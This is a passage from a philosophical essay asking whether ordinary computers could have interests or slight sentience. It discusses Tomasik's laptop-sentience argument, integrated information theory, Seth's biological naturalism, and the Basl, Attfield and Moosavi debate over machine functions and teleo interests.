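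In the original experiment, with about ten people in each group, the average rating was 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on the other. Heyselaar tested 132 people, 74 on the same computer and 58 on the other, and both groups averaged 5.7. The answers varied about equally in the two groups, whereas in the original study they varied less among those who used the same computer.

Heyselaar suggests that people respond socially only to technology that is new to them. Her experiment fits that explanation but does not test it, because it included no new technology for comparison. The groups in the original study were also so small that chance may have exaggerated the effect. She adds that participants may have assumed the two computers were connected and been polite on both. *The Media Equation Does Not Always Apply*, by Goldstein, Alsiö and Werdenhoff, had already reported that people were not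 polite to small computers.

Researchers still disagree about newer machines. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* accepts the failed replication for desktop computers but predicts that the effect will hold for chatbots. In the experiments reported in *One size fits all?*, people treated robots less considerately than they treated other people.

Neither the politeness found in the 1990s nor its absence in the 2022 replication shows whether computers have interests, because both studies measured how people behave. The theory behind the original study described participants' politeness as automatic and unconscious, and did not claim that they believed the computer had feelings. A lack of politeness doesn't show that something has no interests either, since visitors who talk over an unresponsive patient as if she were not there may be wrong about her. The original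 experiment could support some caution about first impressions. If a few lines of text can make people behave as though a computer might take offence, a feeling that the computer wants something is poor evidence that it does.

### Duties that nobody could discover

Perhaps people could ignore a computer's preferences even if it had some, because nobody could find out what they were. Basl defends this view by distinguishing permissible acts from excusable ones. He imagines a woman who buys a car after careful thought. On a trip to Washington, she accidentally kills the President, who has run into the street, and the death leads to a stock market crash and several wars. If an act is right only when it has the best results, buying the car was wrong. But she could not have foreseen those results, so nobody should hold her responsible.

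Basl argues that even if computers had likes and dislikes, people would have no idea what they were, because there is no more reason to think that a computer enjoys doing what it was programmed to do than that it hates it. An owner who kept her laptop running to be kind might be prolonging something it could not stand. Basl concludes that if people have duties to take a computer's preferences into account, they are excused for failing to carry them out. He adds that on some views, a person has no duty at all if she could not possibly know of it. On those views, people do nothing wrong in treating the computer as a mere machine.

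This is a good reason not to blame the owner, but it does not show that the computer has no interests, because it is about what people should do when the computer might have interests and they don't know. It therefore does not support the original argument. It may explain why that argument seems convincing, since in everyday life people act the same way whether they believe "we can safely ignore its preferences" or "it has no preferences".

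The excuse also depends on people being unable to find out. A doctor in 1980 who took an unresponsive patient to be unaware had no brain test that could have revealed her mistake. A doctor with access to a suitable scanner today has a weaker excuse, though Bodien and colleagues note that clinical guidelines disagree about whether to use these tests routinely or study them further first. Basl accepts a similar limit. He thinks people may treat current machines as mere machines until they can tell whether the machines are conscious, or until they have good reason to think they are creating consciousness and some idea of the machines' attitudes.

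### Reading the program

Programmers write an ordinary program as a series of instructions that another programmer can read line by line, which nobody can do with a brain. This seems to weaken Basl's claim that nobody could discover what a computer likes or dislikes. Reading a modern operating system this way would take an enormous amount of work, because it has tens of millions of lines. Many companies also release only the compiled version of a program, a long list of numerical instructions that is much harder to understand. But these are problems of time and access, and they hardly arise for a small program.

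Reading the script that displays a request not to be switched off takes a few seconds. It contains an instruction to display that text, and nothing in it checks whether the power is on or acts to keep it on. A careful reader of malware code might find an instruction to display a plea for mercy whenever the user tries to delete the program, although criminals often disguise their code to make it hard to read.

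A reader of the program would have to look at what the instructions do and ignore the names the programmer chose. Suppose a cooling program stored a number named "distress" that rose with the temperature and started the fan when it reached 60. The program would run exactly as before if the programmer renamed the number "x7", so the name is not evidence of distress. Any such evidence would have to come from how the rest of the program uses the number.

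The reader's conclusion would depend on her account of preferences. If having a preference requires a general aim that can guide many different actions, she could search for one and establish that the script has none. An owner who accepted this account would not need Basl's excuse, because she would know that the script had no preference for her to neglect. If preferences require feeling, the reader would also need to know which kinds of processing produce feelings. Basl similarly says that people may remain largely ignorant about machines unless they understand what mental capacities depend on. The reader of a short program has a complete description of it, which neuroscientists lack for the brain, but like them she has no agreed theory of which processes produce feelings.

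Reading more of a computer's code would not tell us which theory of feeling is correct. If the computer had a feeling that didn't affect which instruction ran next, its code would be the same as it would be without the feeling. Two people could therefore agree about what every instruction does and still disagree about whether a laptop feels anything, because one thinks that feeling requires a complicated brain and the other thinks that even comparing two numbers involves a trace of feeling.

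## The argument that an ordinary computer is slightly sentient

Brian Tomasik, a researcher who writes about reducing suffering, thinks that even very simple processing involves a trace of feeling. In *Why Your Laptop May Be Marginally Sentient*, Tomasik (2014) applies this view to personal computers. His argument rests mainly on the operating system and common programs, and does not require AI software.

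A mind takes in information, attends to some of it, remembers, keeps track of its own condition and pursues goals. Tomasik thinks being conscious consists in carrying out operations like these. Each operation has cruder and more sophisticated versions, and a laptop has crude versions of many of them. He sees no point on this scale at which feeling suddenly begins, so he concludes that the laptop has a small amount of it.

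### Why Tomasik denies that there is a threshold

In *Flavors of Computation Are Flavors of Consciousness* (2014), Tomasik argues that consciousness has no cutoff. He imagines describing a person's brain to a stranger in complete physical detail, without using words such as "vision" or "feeling". The stranger would very likely conclude, wrongly, that the thing was an automaton. Tomasik infers that people should not trust their impression that a simple creature or machine is "just" reacting.

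Tomasik then considers where a cutoff might lie. One proposal is that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely enough for memory, speech and other systems to use it. He replies that the difference between wide and narrow broadcasting is a matter of degree, and he expects the same of any other proposed cutoff.

The story of the stranger is a good answer to someone who dismisses the laptop only because engineers understand how it works. But it gives no positive reason to think the laptop feels anything, since the stranger would also call a washing machine an automaton, and most people would agree with him.

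Tomasik counts any lawlike change from one condition to another as a computation, so he thinks every physical process is slightly conscious, including those in a washing machine or Singer's stone. This is a form of *panpsychism*, the doctrine that mind exists throughout nature. For Tomasik, the interesting question about a laptop is therefore how sentient it is. He ranks it above plants and thinks computers are probably the most sentient things in a house apart from the people, pets and insects. He bases this ranking on how much a laptop has in common with a brain.

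### Attention, welfare and Task Manager

Tomasik lists more than twenty parallels between computers and brains. Some are loose, such as comparing antivirus software to an immune system, but others involve functions that scientists connect with consciousness.

The scheduler divides processor time among programs, which Tomasik compares to attention. Psychologists distinguish attention that a loud noise captures from attention that a person directs towards a task. Tomasik finds a version of each in a laptop, where a key press interrupts the processor and priority settings favour some programs over others.

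A second parallel concerns welfare. The operating system measures the machine's speed, memory use and network traffic. It may warn the user when memory runs short and may close programs that have stopped responding. Tomasik treats these measurements as one way to measure the computer's welfare, and describes closing a frozen program as an effort to improve it.

Tomasik compares Task Manager at length to the brain's model of its own attention, as described in the neuroscientist Michael Graziano's *attention schema theory*. Task Manager is a Windows tool that lists the running programs and the share of processor time and memory that each one uses. According to Graziano, signals in the brain compete for limited processing, and a person attends to whatever wins. He says the brain builds a simplified model of this process, which leaves out the nerve cells and represents the person as simply being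 aware of something. Graziano identifies awareness with this model, and thinks the brain uses it to help control attention.

Tomasik rewrites a summary of the theory by Graziano and his colleague Taylor Webb, replacing signals with programs. A web browser competes with other programs for the processor and gets a large share of its time. Task Manager represents this share as a percentage and omits how the scheduler works. Tomasik calls it a very crude attention schema. He offers Task Manager as one example of many, and he doesn't think that a laptop loses consciousness when the user closes the program.

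The comparison is weakest on control. Normally the user reads the percentages and decides to lower a program's priority or end it, and the scheduler doesn't use the display to choose which program runs. Tomasik replies that engineers could extend Task Manager to do the user's part automatically, and that other computer systems already do something similar. The scheduler's record of how long each program has waited may be a better example, because it affects which program runs next. But Graziano's model also explains why people report being aware of things, and neither a waiting time nor a percentage represents the laptop as aware of anything.

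Tomasik also uses the parallels to compare older software with AI. In the 2017 version of the essay, he wrote that a 1995 operating system is closer to a brain than a 2015 image classifier taken on its own. A later version on his website, Reducing Suffering, says "arguably closer". The classifier turns a picture into a label such as "cat", which no 1995 operating system could do, but it does not divide its time between tasks, keep a log of its activity or monitor its own condition. Tomasik is right if closeness to a brain means having many of the same kinds of function, but the classifier may be closer if it means performing a function in a similar way, since engineers took some of the ideas behind such classifiers from research on animal vision.

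### What Tomasik concedes

Tomasik admits that it is "not very clear what a computer wants and what would make it suffer". Computers lack the pronounced representations of reward that he attributes to insects, and they do not learn from reward unless they run a program designed to do so. An operating system's goals, such as keeping programs from interfering with one another, seem abstract to him, though he points out that people also have abstract goals, such as reading a particular book. But a reader usually enjoys the book or is disappointed by it, and Tomasik identifies nothing similar in an operating system that achieves its goals.

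He also asks whether laptops have emotions, and suggests four marks of a strong emotion:

- It quickly changes how the brain operates. A laptop slows down suddenly when its memory fills up and it starts using the disk instead.
- It affects memory more than ordinary thoughts do. Saving a file or installing a program leaves a lasting record.
- It changes the state of the body. A laptop dims its screen when the battery runs low, and starts its fan when it gets hot.
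- It changes later behaviour through learning from reward. Tomasik can think of few examples in an ordinary operating system.

He finds it hard to name any basic event in a laptop that has all four marks, and concludes that laptops are less emotional than people but not wholly unemotional. The examples support a weaker conclusion, because the marks suggest emotion partly by occurring together, as when fear makes a person's heart race and fixes the moment in her memory. In the laptop, they come from unrelated mechanisms. Saving a file does not start the fan, and a user can save a shopping list as permanently as a battery warning.

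### From resemblance to sentience

Many of the parallels rely on words that engineers borrowed from psychology and medicine, such as "memory", "sleep" and "virus". Seth (2025), in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, gives an example of how such words can mislead. People say language models "hallucinate" when they produce falsehoods. In people, hallucination is mainly a disturbance of perception, so the word implies that the models have experiences. Seth prefers "confabulate", which means making things up without realising it.

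A shared word may still refer to a shared mechanism, so each parallel needs checking. In the case of attention, when a person attends to one conversation at a party, her brain processes it more deeply than the others, and she may be unable to say afterwards what the others were about. But a scheduler that gives a program less processor time has little effect on how thoroughly the computer does the work, because the program normally carries out the same instructions and gets the same answer later.

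Tomasik accepts that brains and laptops are built differently, but replies that someone could also write an article on ten important differences between Chinese and American culture. He argues that being able to compare two things in such detail shows how similar they are. This argument is unconvincing, because someone could also list ten detailed differences between a whale and a submarine, and that wouldn't suggest that the submarine is sentient.

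In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Brian Tomasik* (2016), Luke Muehlhauser, then a research analyst at the grantmaking organisation, agreed with Tomasik that consciousness depends on what a system does and has no sharp boundary. But he denied that everything must therefore be slightly conscious. The concept of furniture has fuzzy borders too, but an electron is not even slightly furniture. He thought a system must have certain features interacting in the right way before it has any consciousness at all.

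Tomasik answered with an imaginary agent that only wants to make as many tables as possible. If it had to choose between one table and an unimaginably large number of electrons, it would have to decide whether each electron counted as a table to some tiny degree. But the agent could decide that electrons don't count at all. A man with a full head of hair is not slightly bald, even though nobody can say exactly how many hairs he would have to lose to become bald. Muehlhauser's objection therefore succeeds against the general claim that everything is slightly sentient, but it doesn't settle whether a laptop is a borderline case of sentience or clearly not sentient.

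Tomasik tentatively suggested measuring this by comparing a program's size with that of a brain-like, general-purpose AI system. A modern operating system would score high, but many of its lines of code may only support particular printers and graphics cards. Tomasik added that changes in what a program does would also matter.

Daniel Dennett agrees with Tomasik that consciousness comes in degrees, but he appears not to extend it to ordinary computers. In *Consciousness Explained*, he describes the conscious mind as something like a step-by-step computer that the brain imitates on its parallel hardware. The philosopher Tadeusz Zawidzki asked why, in that case, real step-by-step computers such as desktop machines are not conscious. According to Tomasik, Dennett answered that brains need to reflect on themselves much more than computers do. Tomasik replies that self-reflection is also a matter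 of degree, so laptops may have a little.

A laptop monitors itself, but it uses each measurement only for a narrow purpose, such as cooling the processor or saving power. A person who notices that she is tired can use that fact in deciding almost anything, including whether to drive and whether her bad temper is justified. If this flexible use is what Dennett means by self-reflection, taking more measurements would hardly bring a laptop closer to it.

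### Integrated information theory

*Integrated information theory* (IIT), developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, conflicts with an earlier step in Tomasik's argument. It holds that consciousness depends on how the parts of a physical system affect one another, not on the functions the system performs. To apply the theory, a researcher works out how the state of each part influences the others, finds the division of the system that makes the least difference, and calculates how much of the system's causal influence on itself that division would remove. The result, written φ (phi), is zero if the separate parts account for everything the whole does.

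*Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) applies the theory to pairs made up of a small system and a basic computer that exactly simulates it. It concludes that two systems can do the same things without having the same experience, whatever the simulated system does. *Only what exists can cause* (Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues, 2022) describes one such pair. Four connected logic gates form a single system with φ above zero. The computer that simulates them has 117 gates, and its φ as a whole is zero, but some of its parts, such as the memory registers and the clock, have φ above zero. According to the theory, these parts have experiences, which would be the same whatever the computer was simulating.

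*Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) sets out and criticises the usual explanation, that each transistor's behaviour depends on only a tiny fraction of the others. If this is also true of a laptop, its scheduler and Task Manager are no evidence that it is sentient, because running different software would not make the machine as a whole conscious.

IIT still allows for very simple experiences. *Consciousness* (2014), an exposition of the theory, accepts that a light sensor connected to a one-bit memory would be conscious of a single distinction, between "this" and "not this". But in IIT, small experiences do not add up to a larger one, just as two people in conversation do not form a third mind. A laptop might therefore contain many tiny experiences without being conscious itself. Tomasik cites IIT to support the idea that consciousness is widespread, but under IIT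 any experiences in a laptop would belong to its parts.

The verdict on laptops is an extrapolation, because nobody can calculate φ exactly for a realistic system. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) says only that a physical computer would "likely" break down into many parts, and accepts that a suitably built silicon brain could be conscious. *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* (2025) leaves open whether a computer's physical structure could make it conscious. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) objects to using hardware elements as the units of analysis, and suggests that researchers could apply the theory to other units. More fundamentally, Tomasik thinks that consciousness depends on what a system does, so he would reject any theory on which two machines doing the same thing at every level of detail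 differed in consciousness.

### Consciousness and life

Seth defends *biological naturalism*, the view that only living things are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He argues that a brain's most basic task is to keep the body alive. The brain predicts internal conditions such as blood pressure and acts to keep them within limits, and Seth thinks this regulation explains why emotions feel good or bad. Regulation occurs even in single cells, which continually rebuild their own material and boundaries. A computer produces data from other data but doesn't produce its own material or boundaries.

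Regulation alone does not distinguish a laptop from an animal, because a fan controller also keeps a temperature within limits. Seth's point about self-production gives a real difference. A laptop can be switched off for a year and then started again because it does not need constant activity to stay intact, whereas a mouse would die if its cells stopped maintaining themselves for an hour.

Seth says that his arguments do not disprove the view that the right computations are enough for consciousness. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, objects that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. Tomasik, writing a decade before Seth's article, doubted that being alive and able to reproduce had much to do with sentience. That doubt does not answer Seth's specific account of how staying alive could produce feeling. Though speculative, this account offers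 an explanation of why some states feel good and others bad, which a list of similarities between computers and brains does not.

### Which states would be good or bad for the machine

Even if Tomasik is right that a laptop is slightly sentient, it may not have interests. He uses "sentient" and "conscious" interchangeably, but Seth avoids "sentience" because some writers use it for mere responsiveness and others for experience that feels good or bad. The parallels with attention and self-monitoring support, at most, a trace of consciousness. On DeGrazia's account, a conscious laptop would have interests only if some of its experiences were pleasant or unpleasant. Even then, nobody could protect those interests without knowing which events felt good and which felt bad.

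Tomasik's proposal about performance seems to offer an answer, since it implies that a laptop does well when it runs fast and has memory to spare. But engineers chose to measure speed and memory because users care about them. Task Manager would show the same 100 per cent processor use whether the laptop was enjoying itself or straining, and it might be doing either. The proposal also leaves it unclear whose welfare is at stake, because Tomasik allows that different programs may have different forms of welfare. If the operating system closes a frozen browser, the machine's performance improves, but the browser can no longer do what it was doing.

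A more promising approach starts from suffering. In *Flavors of Computation Are Flavors of Consciousness*, Tomasik lists operations that agony presumably includes. The brain classifies something as bad, reacts against it and focuses attention on it. It also remembers the experience as something to avoid, learns not to repeat what led to it, and tries to escape even if that means giving up other things it values.

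Overheating is probably the closest an ordinary laptop comes to this, because the machine reacts to the heat and will switch itself off if cooling fails, even if the user loses unsaved work. The laptop may log the event, but it does not learn to avoid whatever made it hot. If the user opens the same demanding game the next day, it will overheat again.

It is also doubtful that the laptop classifies heat as *bad*. The controller compares a number with a limit and switches something on. An engineer could use the same sensor and comparison to keep an incubator warm, by connecting them to a heater that runs until the temperature reaches the limit. The comparison doesn't make a high reading unpleasant in the laptop or welcome in the incubator, since the devices differ only in what they do next. If heat is bad for the laptop just because the laptop acts to reduce it, then the laptop's slight sentience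 plays no part in explaining why heat is bad for it, because a controller that felt nothing would act the same way.

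## Whether a computer's functions give it a good of its own

Heat could be bad for a laptop because of what its parts are for, even if the laptop feels nothing. Some environmental philosophers make the same kind of claim about plants. They defend *biocentrism*, the view that all living things, including trees and fungi, have interests that people should consider. They usually argue that an organism's parts work towards ends such as survival, so whatever helps towards those ends is good for the organism. A laptop's parts also work towards ends, so the argument may imply that many more things have interests than biocentrists intend.

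### How a plant could have interests without a mind

In *The Function Argument for Ascribing Interests*, Parisa Moosavi traces the argument through several writers. Kenneth Goodpaster wrote in 1978 that plants have "obvious tendencies to maintain and heal themselves", which he thought made it hard to deny that they have interests. Paul Taylor (1986) described every organism as a centre of life that pursues its own good in its own way. He used "interests" only for what an organism takes an interest in, so he said that a tree has a good of its own but not that it has interests. He and Goodpaster differ on this point mostly in vocabulary.

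Philosophers who say trees have interests have to show that they are not simply reading human wishes into them. In *Machines as Moral Patients We Shouldn't Care About (Yet)*, Basl says that a tree's interests must be neither arbitrary nor derivative. If acid is bad for a maple only because people like maples, the interest belongs to the people. But gardeners buy weed killer precisely because it is bad for weeds. Feinberg thought talk of flourishing weeds was ironic or metaphorical, but gardeners seem to take the label on a bottle of weed killer literally. Basl adds that the way people talk is only a starting point, so a defender of plant interests still has to explain where a weed's ends come from.

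Gary Varner (1998) and many later writers found the explanation in natural selection. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping sound. According to the *selected-effect account* of function, which grew out of work by the philosopher Larry Wright in the 1970s, pumping is the heart's function because it explains why animals have hearts. Ancestors whose hearts pumped well left more descendants, who inherited similar hearts. The thumping made no such difference, so it is a side effect. The account also explains why a heart that cannot pump is defective but one that pumped silently would not be.

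A trait that natural selection preserved has an end that does not depend on anybody's wishes. Selection itself has no aims, and some traits exist by chance or as by-products of others. In a 2019 book that Moosavi discusses at length, Basl used this idea to define interests. Something is good for an organism without feelings if it promotes one of the organism's ends, and bad if it frustrates one. The organism has an end if selection favoured individuals among its ancestors for achieving it. If maples whose leaves caught more light left more descendants, then catching light is one of a maple's ends, and a new shed that shades the tree is bad for it.

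Engineers also keep parts because of what they do. A laptop's fan cools the processor and makes noise, but manufacturers include it for the cooling. Basl argues that deliberate design can give a thing ends even if natural selection cannot. It may even be more literally true that a fan is there to cool the processor than that a heart is there to pump blood, because somebody had the fan's purpose in mind. Learning by trial and error might also give parts their functions.

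Varner nevertheless argued that machines have no interests because natural selection did not produce them. Moosavi replies that Varner never explains why only natural selection should count. Varner's view also wrongly implies that living organisms that synthetic biologists design and build would have no interests, however much they resembled natural ones. According to the philosopher Mark Bedau, the replicating crystals that form clay can meet the conditions for natural selection, although nobody thinks that clay has interests.

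### Kaufman's challenge and Attfield's reply

In *Machines, Sentience, and the Scope of Morality* (1994), Frederik Kaufman challenged biocentrists by comparing plants to machines. *A Framework for Grounding the Moral Status of Intelligent Machines* (Michael Scheessele, 2018) quotes the main steps of his argument. Kaufman distinguished interests as desires from interests as having a good or well-being. Trees have no desires, so people who say trees have interests must rely on well-being, which they explain as achieving ends. But machines also have ends, and some conditions help machines achieve them. Kaufman argued that if a tree has interests for this reason, so does a machine.

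The defenders of plants usually answered that a machine's ends are not its own, because people gave them to it. Kaufman thought this was irrelevant, because a person can gain or lose by her goals even though they may come from her upbringing and culture. He also considered the reply that machines have no ends at all, because engineers can describe how they work without mentioning purposes. He suggested that the same is true of plants, and that people describe plants in terms of ends mainly because they understand the mechanisms less well. He concluded that having ends is not enough for having interests, which require the capacity for preferences.

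Robin Attfield, in *Preferences, Health, Interests and Value* (1995), argued that plants have a good of their own. He agreed that machines have purposes, which their designers build in. A lawnmower is for cutting grass, however well its owner understands the engine. But he denied that a plant's good consists in achieving ends, because he thought that having ends of one's own requires conscious purposes, which a tree lacks. In his view, a living thing flourishes when it develops most of the capacities typical of its kind, such as growth, self-maintenance and reproduction. It can also be healthy or ill, and health does not depend on preferences, since a person's health can improve or decline while she is in a coma.

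Attfield accepted that some machines resemble living things. A refrigerator, for example, keeps its temperature steady. He also took people's ability to damage a machine as a sign that it has a good of some kind. But he pointed out that people speak of damaging and repairing machines, and of harming and healing organisms. He thought this was because a machine's good depends entirely on human purposes, and he concluded that it would be a misuse of language to say that a machine has interests.

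The point about language is weak for computers. People say that a laptop has caught a virus, and some operating systems report the "health" of its battery. If engineers merely borrowed these words, as they did many others, then ordinary speech is poor evidence for or against a computer having a good of its own. Attfield's list of capacities is better evidence. A laptop does not grow or reproduce, and it maintains itself only in a small way. Its solid-state drive, for example, detects memory cells that are wearing out and moves their data to spare ones. But the drive has a fixed number of spares and cannot make more, whereas a maple grows new leaves every spring.

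Kaufman had also asked about an organism that arose by spontaneous generation, with no ancestors. Attfield agreed that it would have the same interests as an ordinary organism of the same structure, because it would have the same capacities. This concession is sensible, but it weakens what he says about human purposes. If the origin of a tree's capacities does not matter, it is hard to see why the origin of a machine's should. A machine that grew, repaired itself and copied itself would apparently have interests even if engineers had designed every part.

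An ordinary laptop lacks those capacities, so Attfield can still exclude it. But he would have to explain why the capacity to grow gives a thing a good of its own when the capacity to calculate does not. He answers that growth belongs to the nature of a living thing, but this assumes that living things are special in the way Kaufman questioned.

### Ends that depend on people

Basl thinks critics confuse two ways a machine's ends might depend on people. The first, *use derivativeness*, is that the machine exists only because people have a use for it. The second, *explanatory derivativeness*, is that nobody can explain why its parts work towards ends without mentioning what conscious beings intended. He argues that both are true of some living things, which still have interests.

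Crops exist because people use them, but Basl says that a drought would be bad for a field of corn even if the farmer had abandoned it. According to Moosavi, Basl and Ronald Sandler make the same point about a sheep bred for human use. Breaking its legs would be bad for the sheep whether or not anybody cared. By analogy, a leaking roof would be bad for a laptop left running in an empty office.

Basl illustrates explanatory derivativeness with dogs, whose traits are partly a result of early humans' intentions. He thinks some plants probably evolved in response to the intentions of other primates. He also imagines having a child and strongly influencing the child's choice of career. Explaining what the child wanted might require mentioning the father's intentions, but a promotion would still benefit the child.

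These examples are weaker than they look, because people changed corn, sheep and dogs without giving them all their ends. Corn's wild ancestors survived and reproduced before anyone farmed them. Attfield similarly points out that cultivated apple trees flourish in much the same way as crab apples. As Moosavi notes, breeders gave Merino sheep long wool, but a Merino's heart and legs have functions that do not depend on the wool trade. The child in Basl's example has feelings and desires, so a promotion can benefit the child in ways unrelated to function. By contrast, any ends that a laptop's parts have came from people.

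Synthetic organisms are a better test, because engineers might one day design a whole one. Scheessele reports that synthetic biologists have made cells that count, add and store simple memories, and he thinks a computer built from living materials like these would arguably be a genuine machine. Drying out does seem bad for such a cell. But the cell takes in nutrients and rebuilds itself, so Attfield could say those capacities are why drying out seems bad for it. The example is good evidence that being designed doesn't prevent a thing from having interests, but it leaves open whether design is enough to create them, which is the question that matters for a laptop.

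Basl states his conclusion as the *Comparable Welfare Thesis*: "If non-sentient organisms have teleo interests, mere machines have teleo interests." By "mere machines" he means machines without the capacity for attitudes. The thesis is conditional, and in the 2014 article he gives no independent argument that machines have teleo interests and adds nothing to the usual case that plants do. The thesis also does not imply its converse, so proving that laptops have teleo interests would not show that maples do.

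People can therefore use the thesis to argue for opposite conclusions. Someone who is sure that acid harms a maple has a reason to think that heat harms a laptop, while someone who shares Feinberg's conviction that mere things have no good of their own has a reason to doubt that acid harms the maple. Moosavi reports that many critics of biocentrism reason in the second way. Basl, in his 2019 book, accepts that artefacts have interests and considers this surprising but tolerable. A reader with no firm opinion about maples can conclude only that she should probably treat the two cases alike.

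### Who benefits from a function

Moosavi thinks that the two cases are different, and that Basl misses the difference because he bases ends on causal history alone. She borrows an example from Bedau, in which a stick floating down a river brushes against a rock and the backwash it creates pins it there. The backwash explains why the stick stays where it is, much as pumping explains why animals have hearts. But nobody would say that the stick is there to create the backwash, or that staying pinned to the rock is good for it.

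She also points out that something with a purpose is often not what benefits when the purpose is met. Eyes are for seeing, but sight benefits the person rather than the eyes. Similarly, the purpose of an exercise routine is to make someone fitter, but the routine doesn't benefit when that person gets fitter.

Moosavi therefore prefers a value-based account of function, which Bedau and Peter McLaughlin have defended. On this account, anyone who says that a part has a function assumes that its work is good for someone or something. A maple's roots would have the function of absorbing water even if there were no people or other creatures to use the tree, so absorbing water must be good for the maple. A car carries people, makes noise and pollutes the air, but only carrying people is its function, because that is the effect people find useful. If a car came into existence by chance in a world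 without people, it would have the same parts and abilities, but Moosavi thinks it would have no functions and could not malfunction.

On Moosavi's account, the same would be true of a laptop that formed by chance on an empty planet. Its fan might start at 60 degrees, but the cooling would not be a success, and a dead battery would not be a failure. That seems right about the low-battery warning, which has no point without a reader. It is less obvious about the fan, which keeps the rest of the machine working. Moosavi's account cannot accommodate the intuition that the cooling is good for this laptop.

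The way people use the word "function" gives her distinction some support. Daniel Nicholson, whom Moosavi cites, observes that people attribute functions to whole artefacts but only to the parts of organisms. It makes sense to ask what a laptop is for, but it is strange to ask what a maple is for unless somebody planted the tree for shade. We would expect this if having a function implies that something else benefits.

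Moosavi admits that the argument depends on a value-based account of function, which is controversial because many philosophers of biology want to keep values out of scientific explanation. Critics might also say that she assumes what she sets out to prove. She replies that the account's defenders in the philosophy of biology hold it for reasons unrelated to the ethics of plants, and that it does not specify who benefits.

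She argues only that machines' functions give no reason to attribute interests to them, not that machines have none. A laptop's functions could benefit both the laptop and its owner, just as a cow's digestion is good for both the cow and the farmer. But the cow's digestion would have a function even without the farmer. To show that the laptop is like the cow in this respect, someone would have to show that its fan would have a function even without the owner.

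The *organisational account*, a rival theory of function, offers one way to argue that a computer's functions give it a good of its own. It defines a part's function as what the part does to maintain the system that in turn maintains the part. The heart, for example, pumps blood that feeds the body's cells, including the heart's own. A laptop has a weak version of this loop, because its fan protects the electronics that switch the fan on. In its most developed form, however, the account covers only systems that must be active to continue existing, and a laptop still exists when it is switched off.

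Moosavi doubts that self-maintenance could give a thing interests. She cites Justin Garson's example of panic disorder, in which each attack makes a person watch her body more anxiously, which makes further attacks more likely. The disorder helps maintain itself, but its persistence benefits nobody.

### When "good for" means only "useful for an end"

The objection that teleo interests do not amount to a welfare applies equally to plants and machines. Basl attributes it to Connie Rosati (2009) and Jeff Behrends (2011). On this view, water can help a maple achieve an end without making the maple better off the way recovering from an illness makes a friend better off.

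This is clearer if we replace "good for" or "bad for" with a description of effects. "Heat is bad for the laptop" becomes "heat slows the laptop down and wears out its components", which seems to leave nothing out. "Thirst is bad for the dog" might become "thirst makes the dog less likely to survive and reproduce", but this leaves out that thirst is unpleasant for the dog. People disagree about whether such a description leaves anything out for the maple. A biocentrist thinks that the tree itself loses something when acid destroys its leaves, while a follower of Rosati and Behrends can say that the description of the damage is complete.

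The objection is compatible with the Comparable Welfare Thesis, because a laptop and a maple could both have ends and both lack a welfare, but it makes the thesis much less important. Basl does not try to refute the objection, and says that if it is correct, mere machines are not moral patients. To answer it in the laptop's case, someone would have to name something an overheated laptop loses besides its ability to do certain things. Such a loss is easy to name for the dog, and for the maple one can at least point to the tree's life.

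### What a general-purpose machine is for

Most of the examples in this debate are artefacts with one main use. Moosavi discusses a chef's knife, whose designer shaped the blade to rock back and forth while it cuts. A laptop has as many uses as there are programs for it, and its ends can conflict. A game may need the processor to run at full speed while a power-saving setting slows it down. The laptop also seems to acquire an end when its owner installs a program for filing taxes, and to lose that end when she deletes the program.

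A maple also has several ends, and a tree that puts more into its seeds may have less left for its wood. But natural selection worked on the whole tree and favoured combinations of traits that led to more descendants. A laptop's ends have no common standard like this. Its user decides whether the game's performance or battery life matters more, and she may decide differently on a train.

Perhaps the laptop has one very general end: to carry out instructions. In that case, a program that counts upwards forever is as good for the laptop as one that edits a novel, and both are better for it than sitting idle. Almost nothing a program does would be bad for the laptop unless it damaged the hardware. This proposal gives the laptop a definite end but doesn't match what owners mean when they say that something is bad for a computer.

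Malicious software makes the difficulty more obvious. *Ransomware* scrambles the files on a computer so that the owner cannot read them, and the attacker then demands money to restore them. When the ransomware runs without error, it does what its programmer designed it to do. The processor and disk also work as their manufacturers designed them to, calculating, reading and writing as usual, but the owner has lost her photographs.

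If the ransomware is bad for the laptop because it defeats the owner's purposes, then the laptop's good is just the owner's good. If every designer's purposes count, then the criminal has given the laptop a new purpose, and an antivirus program that deletes the ransomware frustrates that purpose. A defender of the laptop's interests could count only the manufacturer's purposes, but the manufacturer built the laptop to run whatever software people install, which includes the ransomware.

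Basl accepts that teleo interests can conflict, as when a parasitic plant feeds on its host. He could treat ransomware as a parasite with ends of its own. But a parasitic plant weakens its host by taking water and nutrients. A laptop runs just as well with scrambled files as with readable ones, so it is unclear what the ransomware takes from the machine.

A value-based account of function handles the case more easily. Moosavi says that an individual user cannot change an artefact's function at will, so a driver who frightens cyclists with his car does not make frightening cyclists the car's function. Similarly, a criminal who takes over a laptop would not change what laptops are for. The ransomware's functions benefit the criminal, the laptop's functions benefit its owner, and the conflict is between those two people.

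### Which part of a computer would have the interests

Some objects have boundaries only because people drew them. Jay Kantor made this kind of point in *The "Interests" of Natural Objects* (1980), in reply to Christopher Stone, who had proposed legal guardians for natural objects. Kantor argued that some things on Stone's list are not objects "naturally" and should be regarded as artificial. A nature reserve whose edge follows a line on a map might be an example. He held that artificial objects of this type have no intrinsic interests, so a right could not protect them for their own sake. In his view, even natural objects with intrinsic interests are owed rights only if they can suffer when someone interferes with those interests.

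Kantor's reasoning applies easily to computers. People decide whether a laptop includes its charger, its external disk or the files its owner keeps on a server. The case also contains at least three candidates for having interests: the hardware, the operating system and each running program. When memory runs out and the operating system closes a program, the operating system does what its programmers intended, the program fails to finish its task, and the hardware is unaffected. Whether this was good or bad for "the computer" depends on which of these has the interests.

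If a computer has a good of its own, it seems most natural to locate that good in the condition of its hardware, which heat, dust and spilt coffee can damage. On that view, a thief who wiped the disk without damaging the machine would have done nothing bad for the computer. Viruses and corrupted files would usually be harmless to it too, although owners worry about them at least as much as about dust.

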